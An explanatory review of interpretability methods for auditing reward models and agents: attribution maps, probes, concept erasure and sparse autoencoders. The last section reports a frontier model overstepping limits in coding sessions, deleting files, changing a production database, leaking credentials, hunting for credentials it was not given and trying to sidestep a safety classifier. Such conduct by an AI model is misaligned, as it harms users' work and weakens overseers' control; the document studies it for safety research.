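Another approach is to express the reward in terms of concepts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that gives each SAE feature a weight, so readers can see which features raise the score. It is harder to tell what the features represent. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Guidance and support", but two of its sample texts are friendly sign-offs that wish the reader well or offer more help. The model may be rewarding either support or polite padding.

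*SteerRM* (2026) reduces this ambiguity by using pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bold text) and one without. It keeps the SAE features that are reliably more active for the formatted version. Someone has to suspect formatting before they can make the pairs.

### Testing the maps

An attribution map can look convincing and have little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several attribution methods for this problem on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct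 labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests.

When the model's weights were randomized, maps made with plain gradients changed, but maps made with guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

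Integrated gradients fell somewhere in between. In maps of a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. However, the ranking of pixels by their signed attributions lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies each average gradient by *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*, which is just the pixel's own value when the baseline is a black image. A person looking at the map could easily miss that the model was broken, but could detect it by comparing the rankings.

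*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. Its modified tests used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps highlighted the right object and differed clearly from those of a random network, and even guided backpropagation passed. This is a fair objection to rejecting a method because it failed the original test, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a map on a task where nobody knows the right answer.

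In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers to see which ones attribution would reveal. To test reliance on a proxy, they trained a network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto bamboo forest. The network then classified backgrounds containing no animal with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. They compared its attribution maps with two versions of a correct map, using a similarity index on which identical images score 1 and random ones score close to 0. The lenient version weighted the background by the map the network produced for the background alone, and all the methods tested scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it. The strict version spread all the weight evenly over the background, and two methods scored below 0.1 against it while the others scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

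Attribution did badly at detecting wrong training labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, and the map for a mislabelled image had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 to the map for the same image in a network trained with the right label. It makes sense that attribution did worse here than on the sky background, because a map can only highlight parts of the picture, and the label isn't one of them.

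Fifty-four people then looked at attribution maps and said, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions are less helpful for detecting a proxy, since a model that relies on one usually gets the right answer.

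### Proxies that nobody suspects

In these experiments, the researchers knew what they had planted, but an auditor usually doesn't know which signal to look for. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around that problem. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and marked one class with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on this signal if adding it to an image from another class switched the prediction more than 85% of the time. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

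When the tag was in the image and the model relied on it, the maps highlighted it. But they often highlighted it when the model didn't rely on it, too. These are the similarities between integrated-gradients maps and a map showing only the tag:

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog photographs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

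For the dog photographs, a highlighted tag gave almost no information about whether the model was using it. This may again be partly because the factor *xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ* makes anything bright stand out against a black baseline.

The researchers also looked at images without the tag, since an auditor who doesn't know about a signal may not have examples of it. They found that the maps didn't clearly show that the model relied on the tag. Their evidence for this is a little odd, because the maps from the tag-reliant and normal models did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers class as weak. But an auditor normally has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an X-ray can't highlight a tag that isn't there.

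*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more positive assessment, suggesting that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also evaluates methods by comparing explanations from models with and without the shortcut. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut, but an auditor would still have to recognise that evidence without a clean model for comparison.

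In the last part of the 2022 study, 200 people used explanations to decide whether to recommend a model. Among those who hadn't been told about possible spurious signals, no method led participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the median rating of faulty models was 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions. Telling SmoothGrad users about the possible signals didn't lower their median rating. The only group that rejected the faulty models had been told about the possible signals and used TCAV, a method that tests how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has named.

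These studies all used images. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar study of text classifiers, which found that the reliability of attribution depended on the task and the type of shortcut. This gives auditors little reason to assume that attribution will be reliable on a new reward model.

### Where a model looks and what it uses there

Even a correct attribution map shows only which parts of the input contributed to the output, not which properties of those parts mattered. Suppose it shows that most of an answer's reward came from its opening, "Great question! You're absolutely right." The reward model could be responding to the agreement, the compliment, the exclamation mark or the confident tone, or it might give extra weight to opening sentences in general. The map would look the same in each case, but these proxies need different fixes.

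The blurred background in the 2022 study is a visual example, and all the attribution methods had trouble revealing it. The background would be in the picture with or without the blur, so a map that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model uses the scenery or its sharpness.

Length is an especially difficult case because no single token contains it. Suppose one reward model adds a point for every token, and another adds a point for every token that contributes to a good explanation. For a long and excellent answer, both models' attributions would be spread evenly over the text. In the worked example, length received 6 out of 8 only because the formula already had a variable called "length". To get the same result for a real reward model, a developer has to define length as a feature and vary it, so they must already have considered that the model might be rewarding length.

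### Agents

Attribution is also harder to use on agents, because it explains one output at a time and an agent produces a long sequence of outputs that feed back into its inputs. When a coding agent runs a command that deletes a database, attribution might trace the command to a sentence the agent wrote three steps earlier, and someone would then have to explain why the agent wrote that sentence.

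In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared attribution on classifiers and agents. The classifiers decided whether a job advertisement was for an IT job. The researchers measured how stable the attribution rankings were when the input changed slightly, and got a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple word-based model and 0.61 for a small neural network. For the agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. A language model read the record of each run and checked it for six types of mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool.

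On the airline tasks, the mistake most strongly associated with failure was losing track of the task's state, for instance by acting on outdated information. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this mistake succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest. These percentages correspond to 19 failed runs, although the paper elsewhere counts 22. Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that reading the record can show where a particular run went wrong, which attribution can't do reliably.

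The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support, because the paper never applied attribution to an agent's neural network. Instead, it trained a separate logistic regression to predict success from the six types of mistake, then explained that regression with SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. SHAP could only rank the six types by how well they predicted failure. No attribution method could have found the faulty step from this regression, because its inputs didn't include individual steps.

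The result for classifiers is also weaker than it sounds, because a stable ranking isn't necessarily correct. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces attributions that barely change when the network's weights are randomized. The comparison does show that the record of a run contains useful evidence, which anyone can read without access to the model. It doesn't show how much attribution could add if applied to the agent's own decisions, one step at a time. Chaduvula and colleagues think this could be informative if it accounted for the other actions available to the agent and included a way to combine the steps.

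### Using attribution to suggest hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them, as they did in their grid experiment. The gradients suggested that the reward function was ignoring the "before" picture, and the handmade grids showed what it was doing instead. If researchers follow every map with a test, a false alarm wastes only the time needed to run that test.

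For language, a counterfactual input is a rewritten answer. To test whether a reward model favours agreement with the user, a researcher could have a language model rewrite answers to remove the agreement, and see whether the reward falls. But the rewriting also changes other things. It might fix the grammar or shorten the answer, for example. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by removing the property in one rewrite, restoring it in another, and comparing the rewards of the two rewritten versions. Both have been through the rewriter, so its unintended changes should largely cancel out.

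*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) looks for edits that reverse a reward model's preference between two answers, and for edits that leave it unchanged. The edits change qualities that people use to judge answers, so a reversal points to a property and not just a place in the text. A given pair may have no edit that reverses the preference.

These tests provide most of the evidence that a model relies on a proxy. Attribution suggests what to test, and its value depends on whether people would have thought of that anyway. They already suspected that length, formatting and flattery were proxies. Seaquest is a better example of attribution's value, because Michaud and colleagues did not expect the score display to be one. It was also an easy case for an attribution map, since the display was in every frame and had its own place on the screen.

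Attribution can also save time. Integrated gradients gives identical results for any two networks that always produce the same outputs, even if they compute them differently, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a requirement for a good method. The attribution therefore summarises how outputs depend on inputs, although calculating the gradients requires access to the model. A tester who could only change inputs and record scores could find much the same dependence, but would need many more runs.

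The approach is of little use against proxies that the map doesn't reveal and the auditor doesn't think of, because nobody tests for them. Repairs can also create new proxies. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that when developers stop a reward model from favouring length, training can push the main model towards flattery or confidence instead. A developer who has fixed length should therefore repeat the tests for the other proxies, including any that the reward model passed the first time.

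## Probing for concepts the model may lack

An attribution map can only highlight parts of the input that a model responds to, so it can miss side effects involving things the model doesn't represent, such as the vase between a robot and its box. If a system tends to damage what it doesn't represent, a developer could instead predict side effects by training probes for things worth protecting and treating each failed probe as a warning.

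Probing for missing concepts could provide a warning before the robot breaks anything, but it relies on the assumptions that a failed probe means the concept is missing and that missing concepts cause side effects. The first is often wrong, and hardly anyone has tested the second directly.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe for vases, a researcher shows the robot many scenes, some with a vase and some without, and records its activations *h* at one layer. A linear probe turns these into a probability that a vase is present:

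*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *w* holds one weight per activation, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for scenes with a vase and close to 0 for the others, while the robot's own network stays fixed. If *h* = (2, 0.5, −1), *w* = (1.5, 0, −1) and *b* = −2, then *w* · *h* + *b* = 2 and *p* is about 0.88.

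The researcher then scores the probe on new scenes. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and reported 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For concepts that come in degrees, they dropped σ and reported *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts.

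A probe's score also needs a baseline, because the camera picture already shows the vase. McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes directly on the network's input for comparison. As they point out, a network can lose information about its input but can't create any. Information can also be present but hard to use, as in an encrypted picture. So "the robot has a vase concept" has to mean that the vase is easy to read from its activations. If a probe does better on the activations than on the input, the network has partly extracted the concept.

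### Three robots and one vase

Suppose the straight path to the box takes 9 seconds and the path around the vase takes 10. Three robots take the straight path and break the vase, each for a different reason.

The unaware robot has no vase concept. Its activations don't distinguish a vase from bare floor.

The habitual robot has a vase concept that doesn't affect its actions. The designer penalised breakages, and the robot's activations clearly represent the vase. But the straight path was nearly always unobstructed in training, so the robot takes it even when a vase is in the way.

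The indifferent robot uses its vase concept, but its objective doesn't penalize broken vases. It predicts that hitting the vase will slow it down by half a second, but the trip will still take 9.5 seconds instead of the 10 it would take to go around. If the vase were heavy enough to slow it down by two seconds, the robot would go around.

A probe for vases fails on the unaware robot and succeeds on the other two. To tell those two apart, a researcher has to intervene, for example by erasing the vase concept and checking whether the robot then treats heavy vases differently.

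| Robot | Vase probe | Effect of erasing the concept | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Fails | Nothing to erase | Sensors or training that let it detect vases |
| Habitual | Succeeds | None | Training that makes its route depend on the vase |
| Indifferent | Succeeds | It stops avoiding heavy vases | A cost for damage in the objective |

The wrong remedy could achieve nothing. Teaching the indifferent robot more about vases would only improve its estimate of the half second. Penalising the unaware robot won't make it avoid something it can't tell from the floor, unless further training also teaches it the difference.

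Amodei and colleagues were mainly describing the indifferent robot. One remedy they discussed is to penalise the robot for changes that wouldn't have happened if it had stood still. They warned that this penalty may depend heavily on how the system represents the environment, which could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing. If the penalty used the unaware robot's own representation, a broken vase might not count as a change at all.

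The faults can also share a cause. A network trained on an objective that ignores vases may not learn much about them, so the robot may lack the concept because of its objective. The failed probe would then result from the bad objective, and training on more pictures of vases might not be enough to fix the problem.

### When a probe fails

A researcher can miss a concept by probing the wrong layer. McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, and found that some concepts, including threats and the difference in piece counts, were easiest to read in an early layer of the trained network and much harder to read in later ones. Someone who had probed only the last layer might have concluded that AlphaZero did not use these concepts. The later layers may have used the information and then discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't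 read.

The probe can also be too restricted. McGrath and colleagues penalised their probes for using many activations, to stop them from fitting noise. They describe a hypothetical chess network that activates a unit for the queen's square when the queen is open to capture. A restricted probe might use only the units for squares where this happens often, and so miss threatened queens elsewhere. Similarly, if most vases in the training scenes stand on tables, a probe may miss a vase on the floor even though the robot represents it.

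The network may also divide up the world differently from the researcher. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to human chess, and tested whether four top grandmasters could learn them from puzzles. A robot might represent vases and lamps only as tall things that tip over easily. That would be enough for the robot to protect them, but a probe that had to tell vases from lamps would fail.

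Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from a failed probe. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, say that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. They are right, at least for linear probes, because a network can use information in ways that a linear probe can't. The image model that counted shapes did this in its middle layers. A failure is more convincing if it occurs at every layer, with varied data, while probes for similar objects succeed.

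### When a probe succeeds

Because a probe is trained, it may learn the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this using ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For a control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising each word's tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

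A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one's accuracy on random tags shows that it could have memorised nearly everything. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech, which was 97.2%.

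Suppose a probe on the robot sorts household objects into fragile and sturdy. The control would give each kind of object a random label. If the probe learned those labels almost as well, it could have succeeded on the real labels by recognising vases and mugs and memorising which ones break, even if the robot represented nothing about fragility.

The control is meant to measure what the probe can do by itself, but a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective of the probes compared. That score suggests the probe can do a lot by itself, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the concept is missing.

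Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained a second set of probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

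Even a selective probe may detect a concept that is correlated with the intended one. If vases always stand on tables in the data, a probe trained to detect vases may detect tables instead. The best protection is to use pairs of scenes that are identical except for the vase.

### Erasing the concept

The version of amnesic probing described earlier removes a single direction from the activations. That is usually not enough, because a new probe can find the same concept along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well the language model BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

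| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (detailed) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relied on part-of-speech information, since removing it did much more damage than removing random directions. Removing information about where phrases start did no damage, although probes could read it about as well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used this information in earlier layers. For grammatical relations, the fall from 94.1% to 7.1% is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it required removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as destructive.

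If we used this test on the robots, we could mistake the indifferent robot for the habitual one if a second copy of the vase concept survived. Something similar happened in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), where OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B moved around a grid described in text. The researchers moved the agent or the goal so that a different move became correct, then copied the activations for the new grid into a run on the old one. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts at copying one layer at a time, but it always changed when they copied all the layers.

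### Concepts in chess and driving networks

AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without seeing any human games. McGrath and colleagues ran positions from 100,000 human games through the network. In the trained network, probes could accurately detect whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. They could also predict the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gave a position, with an *r*² above 0.75. Early in the network's training, probes could predict very little of this score.

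Other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, remained hard to detect with a probe. McGrath and colleagues warn that no particular probe score separates concepts that are present from those that are absent.

AlphaZero presumably learned about capturing queens because doing so helps win games. This gives the side-effect claim some support, since an agent that learns what is useful for its objective may learn little else. Driving networks fit the same pattern. *Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) trained networks to imitate expert drivers, and linear probes could then detect pedestrians, vehicles and red lights in their activations.

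In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts missing from six small models that take in images and text, using simulated street scenes that differed in a single respect. From the middle of the vision component to the last layer, probes could detect whether an object was present, though this became harder as the object got further away. No layer explicitly encoded which way an object was facing.

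The models also answered some questions wrong even though probes could read the correct answers. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, and call it a perceptual failure when the information isn't linearly encoded. The two correspond roughly to the habitual and unaware robots, respectively. The study only tested question answering, so it doesn't show which failures would cause accidents.

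*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), another driving study, comes closest to testing the side-effect claim directly. The researchers used probes to read driving networks' predictions of where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. More training data improved these predictions up to a point and helped the networks ignore distant vehicles. But in simulated near-collisions, the networks often registered the dangerous vehicle too late. When the researchers replaced a wrong prediction inside a network with the correct one, the network's planned route often became safer.

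This is good evidence that a missing representation can contribute to harm and that supplying it can help, but it has two limits. The researchers used another probe to read the safer route from the activations, so they observed an improved plan rather than improved driving. Avoiding other cars is also part of driving well, so the result may not extend to harms outside the task, such as hitting the vase while moving a box.

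The study also suggests a problem with using probes as warnings, since its networks represented other vehicles in general but failed to represent a particular one in time. Similarly, if a vase probe succeeds in 95% of scenes, its users could still overlook that the robot fails to register vases in dim light.

### What language agents represent about consequences

Language models are trained on a lot of text about vases and databases, so they are less likely than a robot trained from scratch to lack these concepts altogether. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, represents what its actions will do in a text-based household game. Before each action, a linear probe predicted whether the target object would end up held, hot, clean, cool or in a given container. The test used cases where the same action had different outcomes, so the probe could not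 predict the outcome from the action's wording alone. Probes scored above 97%, compared with 65% to 68% for a network with random weights.

Probes did equally well on a version of the model that had learned to play from demonstrations, but that version won only 60.4% of unfamiliar games. Guo and colleagues then trained it to rank the same actions under different goals, so that a habit that suited one goal would fail under another. Its success rate rose to 91.8%. The habitual robot needs this sort of remedy. However, they didn't erase the consequences from the activations, so we can't be certain that the model won more games by using them. All five consequences also concerned objects in the task, not damage to anything else.

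In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for a bad action: the agent misjudges the situation, prefers a bad outcome, or fails to act on what it represents. These closely match the three robots. They had GPT-OSS-20B find a key and unlock a door on a small grid. They used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was, and a second model to infer from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best move according to those estimates.

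After the model reasoned, its moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values, and the gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the beliefs became harder to read with probes. Probe accuracy dropped from 34.8% to 13.1% on the agent's exact position, and from 100% to 89.5% on whether the agent had the key. This makes it harder to treat a weak probe as a warning.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the fall in the gap may just reflect a better estimate of the values.

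Some agents represent that an action breaks a rule and still prefer it. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models proposed tool calls and asked them either to judge whether a call should be blocked or to choose what to do next. Probes trained on the judging task also worked on the choosing task, with AUROCs between 0.756 and 0.875 at the best layers.

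The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction that made the models judge a call unsafe. This had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on the choice of action as pushing in a direction derived from the choice itself. That comparison is a little unfair, since they selected the second direction for its effect on actions. In a better test, the model first wrote its judgement and then chose an action. When the researchers kept the written judgement fixed, changing the activations behind it had no more effect on the later choice than a random change of the same size.

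*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a black-box study, makes the same point about harm to a bystander. In one task, a colleague asks an agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Apart from the more cautious proprietary models, general-purpose models carried out harmful requests of this kind in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When asked about the same pages, agents recognised the danger. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80% of its harmful runs but still confirmed the booking. A successful probe for "this will hurt someone" would therefore not have shown that the model would avoid the harm.

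### Testing the claim directly

A direct test would put agents among many breakable things, probe them for a concept of each one, and check whether the agents mostly broke the things for which the probes failed. It would then teach the agents the missing concepts without changing their reward, to see whether they broke fewer things. None of these studies did that. Jeon and colleagues came closest, but they studied a kind of harm that good driving already avoids.

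Evaluations of side effects in tool-using agents usually examine the agents' behavior. According to *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), recent ones focus on calls that change something and treat reading as a wasted call at worst. The paper adds cases in which reading information permanently rules out a change the agent needs to make. An agent could represent every object involved and still miss that reading will rule out the change, so a probe would have to target that consequence.

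Even if the claim held up, most failed probes would be false alarms. For example, AlphaZero presumably has no concept of a vase, but this is harmless because there are no vases in its environment to break. A list of concepts to probe for would also be as incomplete as a list of penalties for breakages.

Probes take little work to run once the labelled examples exist. McGrath and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts at every layer and at many stages of training. A developer could screen a long list of household objects the same way and use the probes' failures to choose which objects to put in the robot's path. Watching how the robot behaves around those objects is a better test of whether it will break them than any probe.

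## Side effects when the model represents the harm

Anthropic studied sessions in which one of its most capable models damaged people's work, and found that internal patterns associated with danger and rule-breaking were often active while the model did the damage. This problem differs from that of the unaware robot, which breaks a vase it doesn't represent.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, contains what is probably the most detailed white-box study so far of side effects in a frontier model. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The study covers actions in coding sessions that were hard or impossible to reverse, and that the user hadn't properly authorised or had explicitly ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's work,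 deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete, changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question, and posting private credentials publicly.

As in the PocketOS incident, the model tended to push through obstacles when it should have stopped and asked. The researchers studied early versions of Mythos Preview in which this tendency was stronger. They believe the final version does it much less often and less severely.

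### Training a sparse autoencoder

Much of the evidence comes from an SAE, which learns from a large collection of a model's activations. For each list of activations *h*, the SAE calculates a strength *f* for every feature and sets any negative strengths to zero. It then tries to rebuild *h* from the features that remain:

*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one feature, and *c* is a constant. There are usually many more features than activations. Training adjusts *c*, the directions and the rule for calculating strengths in order to reduce

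‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₙ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when *ĥ* is close to *h*. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is small when few features are active, and λ sets its weight. The directions have a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing *ĥ*, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

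Suppose *h* = (3, 4), *c* is zero, and the SAE has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild *h* exactly by using the first two features with strengths of 3 and 4, or the third alone with a strength of 5. The penalty is lower for the third feature alone, because the strengths add up to 5 rather than 7. If this combination of activations is common, perhaps because it occurs whenever code deletes data, training will tend to give it its own direction.

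The penalty also makes *ĥ* slightly smaller than *h*. With λ = 1, the total is lowest when the last feature has a strength of 4.5, which gives *ĥ* = (2.7, 3.6). Some SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still only approximate *h*.

This procedure doesn't refer to concepts, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to write. Barez and colleagues discuss several problems with the features themselves. Some never activate, some duplicate each other, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random starting point.

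An SAE can also lack a feature for a concept that the model has. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a failed attempt to use SAE features to measure the model's awareness of being graded, which other methods had detected. The researchers suspected that their SAEs lacked the relevant features or that their way of interpreting features had missed them. A missing "this is destructive" feature, like a failed probe, would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

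### Steering as a test of cause

Reading a feature's activation shows only that the feature correlates with a behavior. If an "unsafe code" feature is active just before a model deletes a database, the feature might have contributed to the deletion, made it less likely, or had no effect and been active only because the model had just read the word "production" in a file.

Steering replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* and leaves the transcript as it was. If deletions then become more or less frequent, the change in activations caused the difference. The vector *v* can be the direction of an SAE feature, or it can come from contrasting examples:

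*v* = average *h* with the concept − average *h* without it

If these averages are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 3), then *v* is (3, 0, −1). Anything the two sets share cancels out, as the middle number does here, so the examples should differ only in the concept. The activations move towards the concept when α is positive and away from it when α is negative.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic made emotion vectors from stories about characters experiencing each emotion. It made persona vectors from the outputs of models told to act with different personalities. The vector for "relaxed" is therefore a pattern found in text about relaxed characters, and it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

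Steering has its own weakness, because pushing activations in almost any direction can change behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a control for this. While testing whether awareness of being evaluated affects behaviour, the researchers also steered with vectors from irrelevant contrasts, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors also increased misbehaviour, though less than the relevant ones did, and one made the output so bad that the researchers left it out of part of the analysis.

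Even a well-controlled steering experiment shows only what happens when someone adds a vector of a chosen size. To find out whether the concept matters in ordinary use, a researcher also has to check how active it is without steering.

### Reading the features in two sessions

In one of the Mythos Preview sessions, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a signature, but the environment lacked the credentials for this. The model searched for credentials it hadn't been given and finally tried to extract them from another running program. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected that program, and grew stronger as the model continued. Another feature, "unsafe and risky code", peaked when the model proposed its most invasive step. The activation verbalizer produced similar descriptions, including the words "longshot" and "risky".

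Features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback and making a lucky discovery were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. That is plausible, but a list of active features can't show which of the two had more influence on the model's actions. Anthropic also notes that neither the SAE nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong, as opposed to unsafe.

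The other session shows how a feature's name can mislead. A safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to leave the user a way to apply the setting. The classifier blocked this too, and the model wrote a clean script.

As the model wrote its second plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these things. The verbalizer described the model as treating the plan as legitimate, with phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, without any judgement that this was wrong. The verbalizer's output can include false details, so this isn't conclusive, but it is a reasonable alternative to what an auditor might conclude from the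 feature names alone, which is that the model was knowingly doing something wrong.

A worrying feature can also be active during a harmless act. During training, a bug left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied some files it was supposed to delete, and a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature became active. But the features weren't active all the time. When the model accidentally ran an overly broad database search that revealed an answer it had been told not to read, no worrying features were active until the answer appeared.

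Anthropic says features of this kind were "often" active during transgressive actions. To use them as an alarm, a developer would also need their false-alarm rate, which Anthropic's account of these actions doesn't give. An SAE has so many features that a researcher searching a transcript afterwards can probably find a few with ominous names. The steering experiments are better evidence because they tested predictions about behaviour that could have failed.

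### Rewinding to just before the damage

For these experiments, the researchers collected real sessions from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code in which the coding agent had acted destructively. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action, had Mythos Preview continue from that point, and checked whether it did something destructive. They then repeated this with various vectors added to the model's activations.

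Destructive actions are rare, so this design saves researchers a long wait for one in sessions started from scratch. It also gives the steered and unsteered models the same history. As in other audits of hand-picked situations, the resulting rates aren't estimates of how often these actions occur in ordinary use.

Mythos Preview sometimes wrote out its reasoning before acting. It was less likely to act destructively when it did, apparently because the reasoning drew attention to the risks. The researchers tested many emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features, and found that these groups had reliable effects:

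| Vectors | Effect of adding them on written reasoning | Effect on destructive actions | Natural level before destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Rigour, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer | Lower |

The effect of rigour is easy to believe, but the effect of emotions is more surprising, and Anthropic calls it "somewhat unexpected". It suggests that negative emotions make people ruminate and feel less able to act, and that the vectors affect the model similarly. A more mundane explanation is that stories about peaceful characters rarely show anyone stopping to worry about what might go wrong, so the "peaceful" vector might mostly represent the absence of worry.

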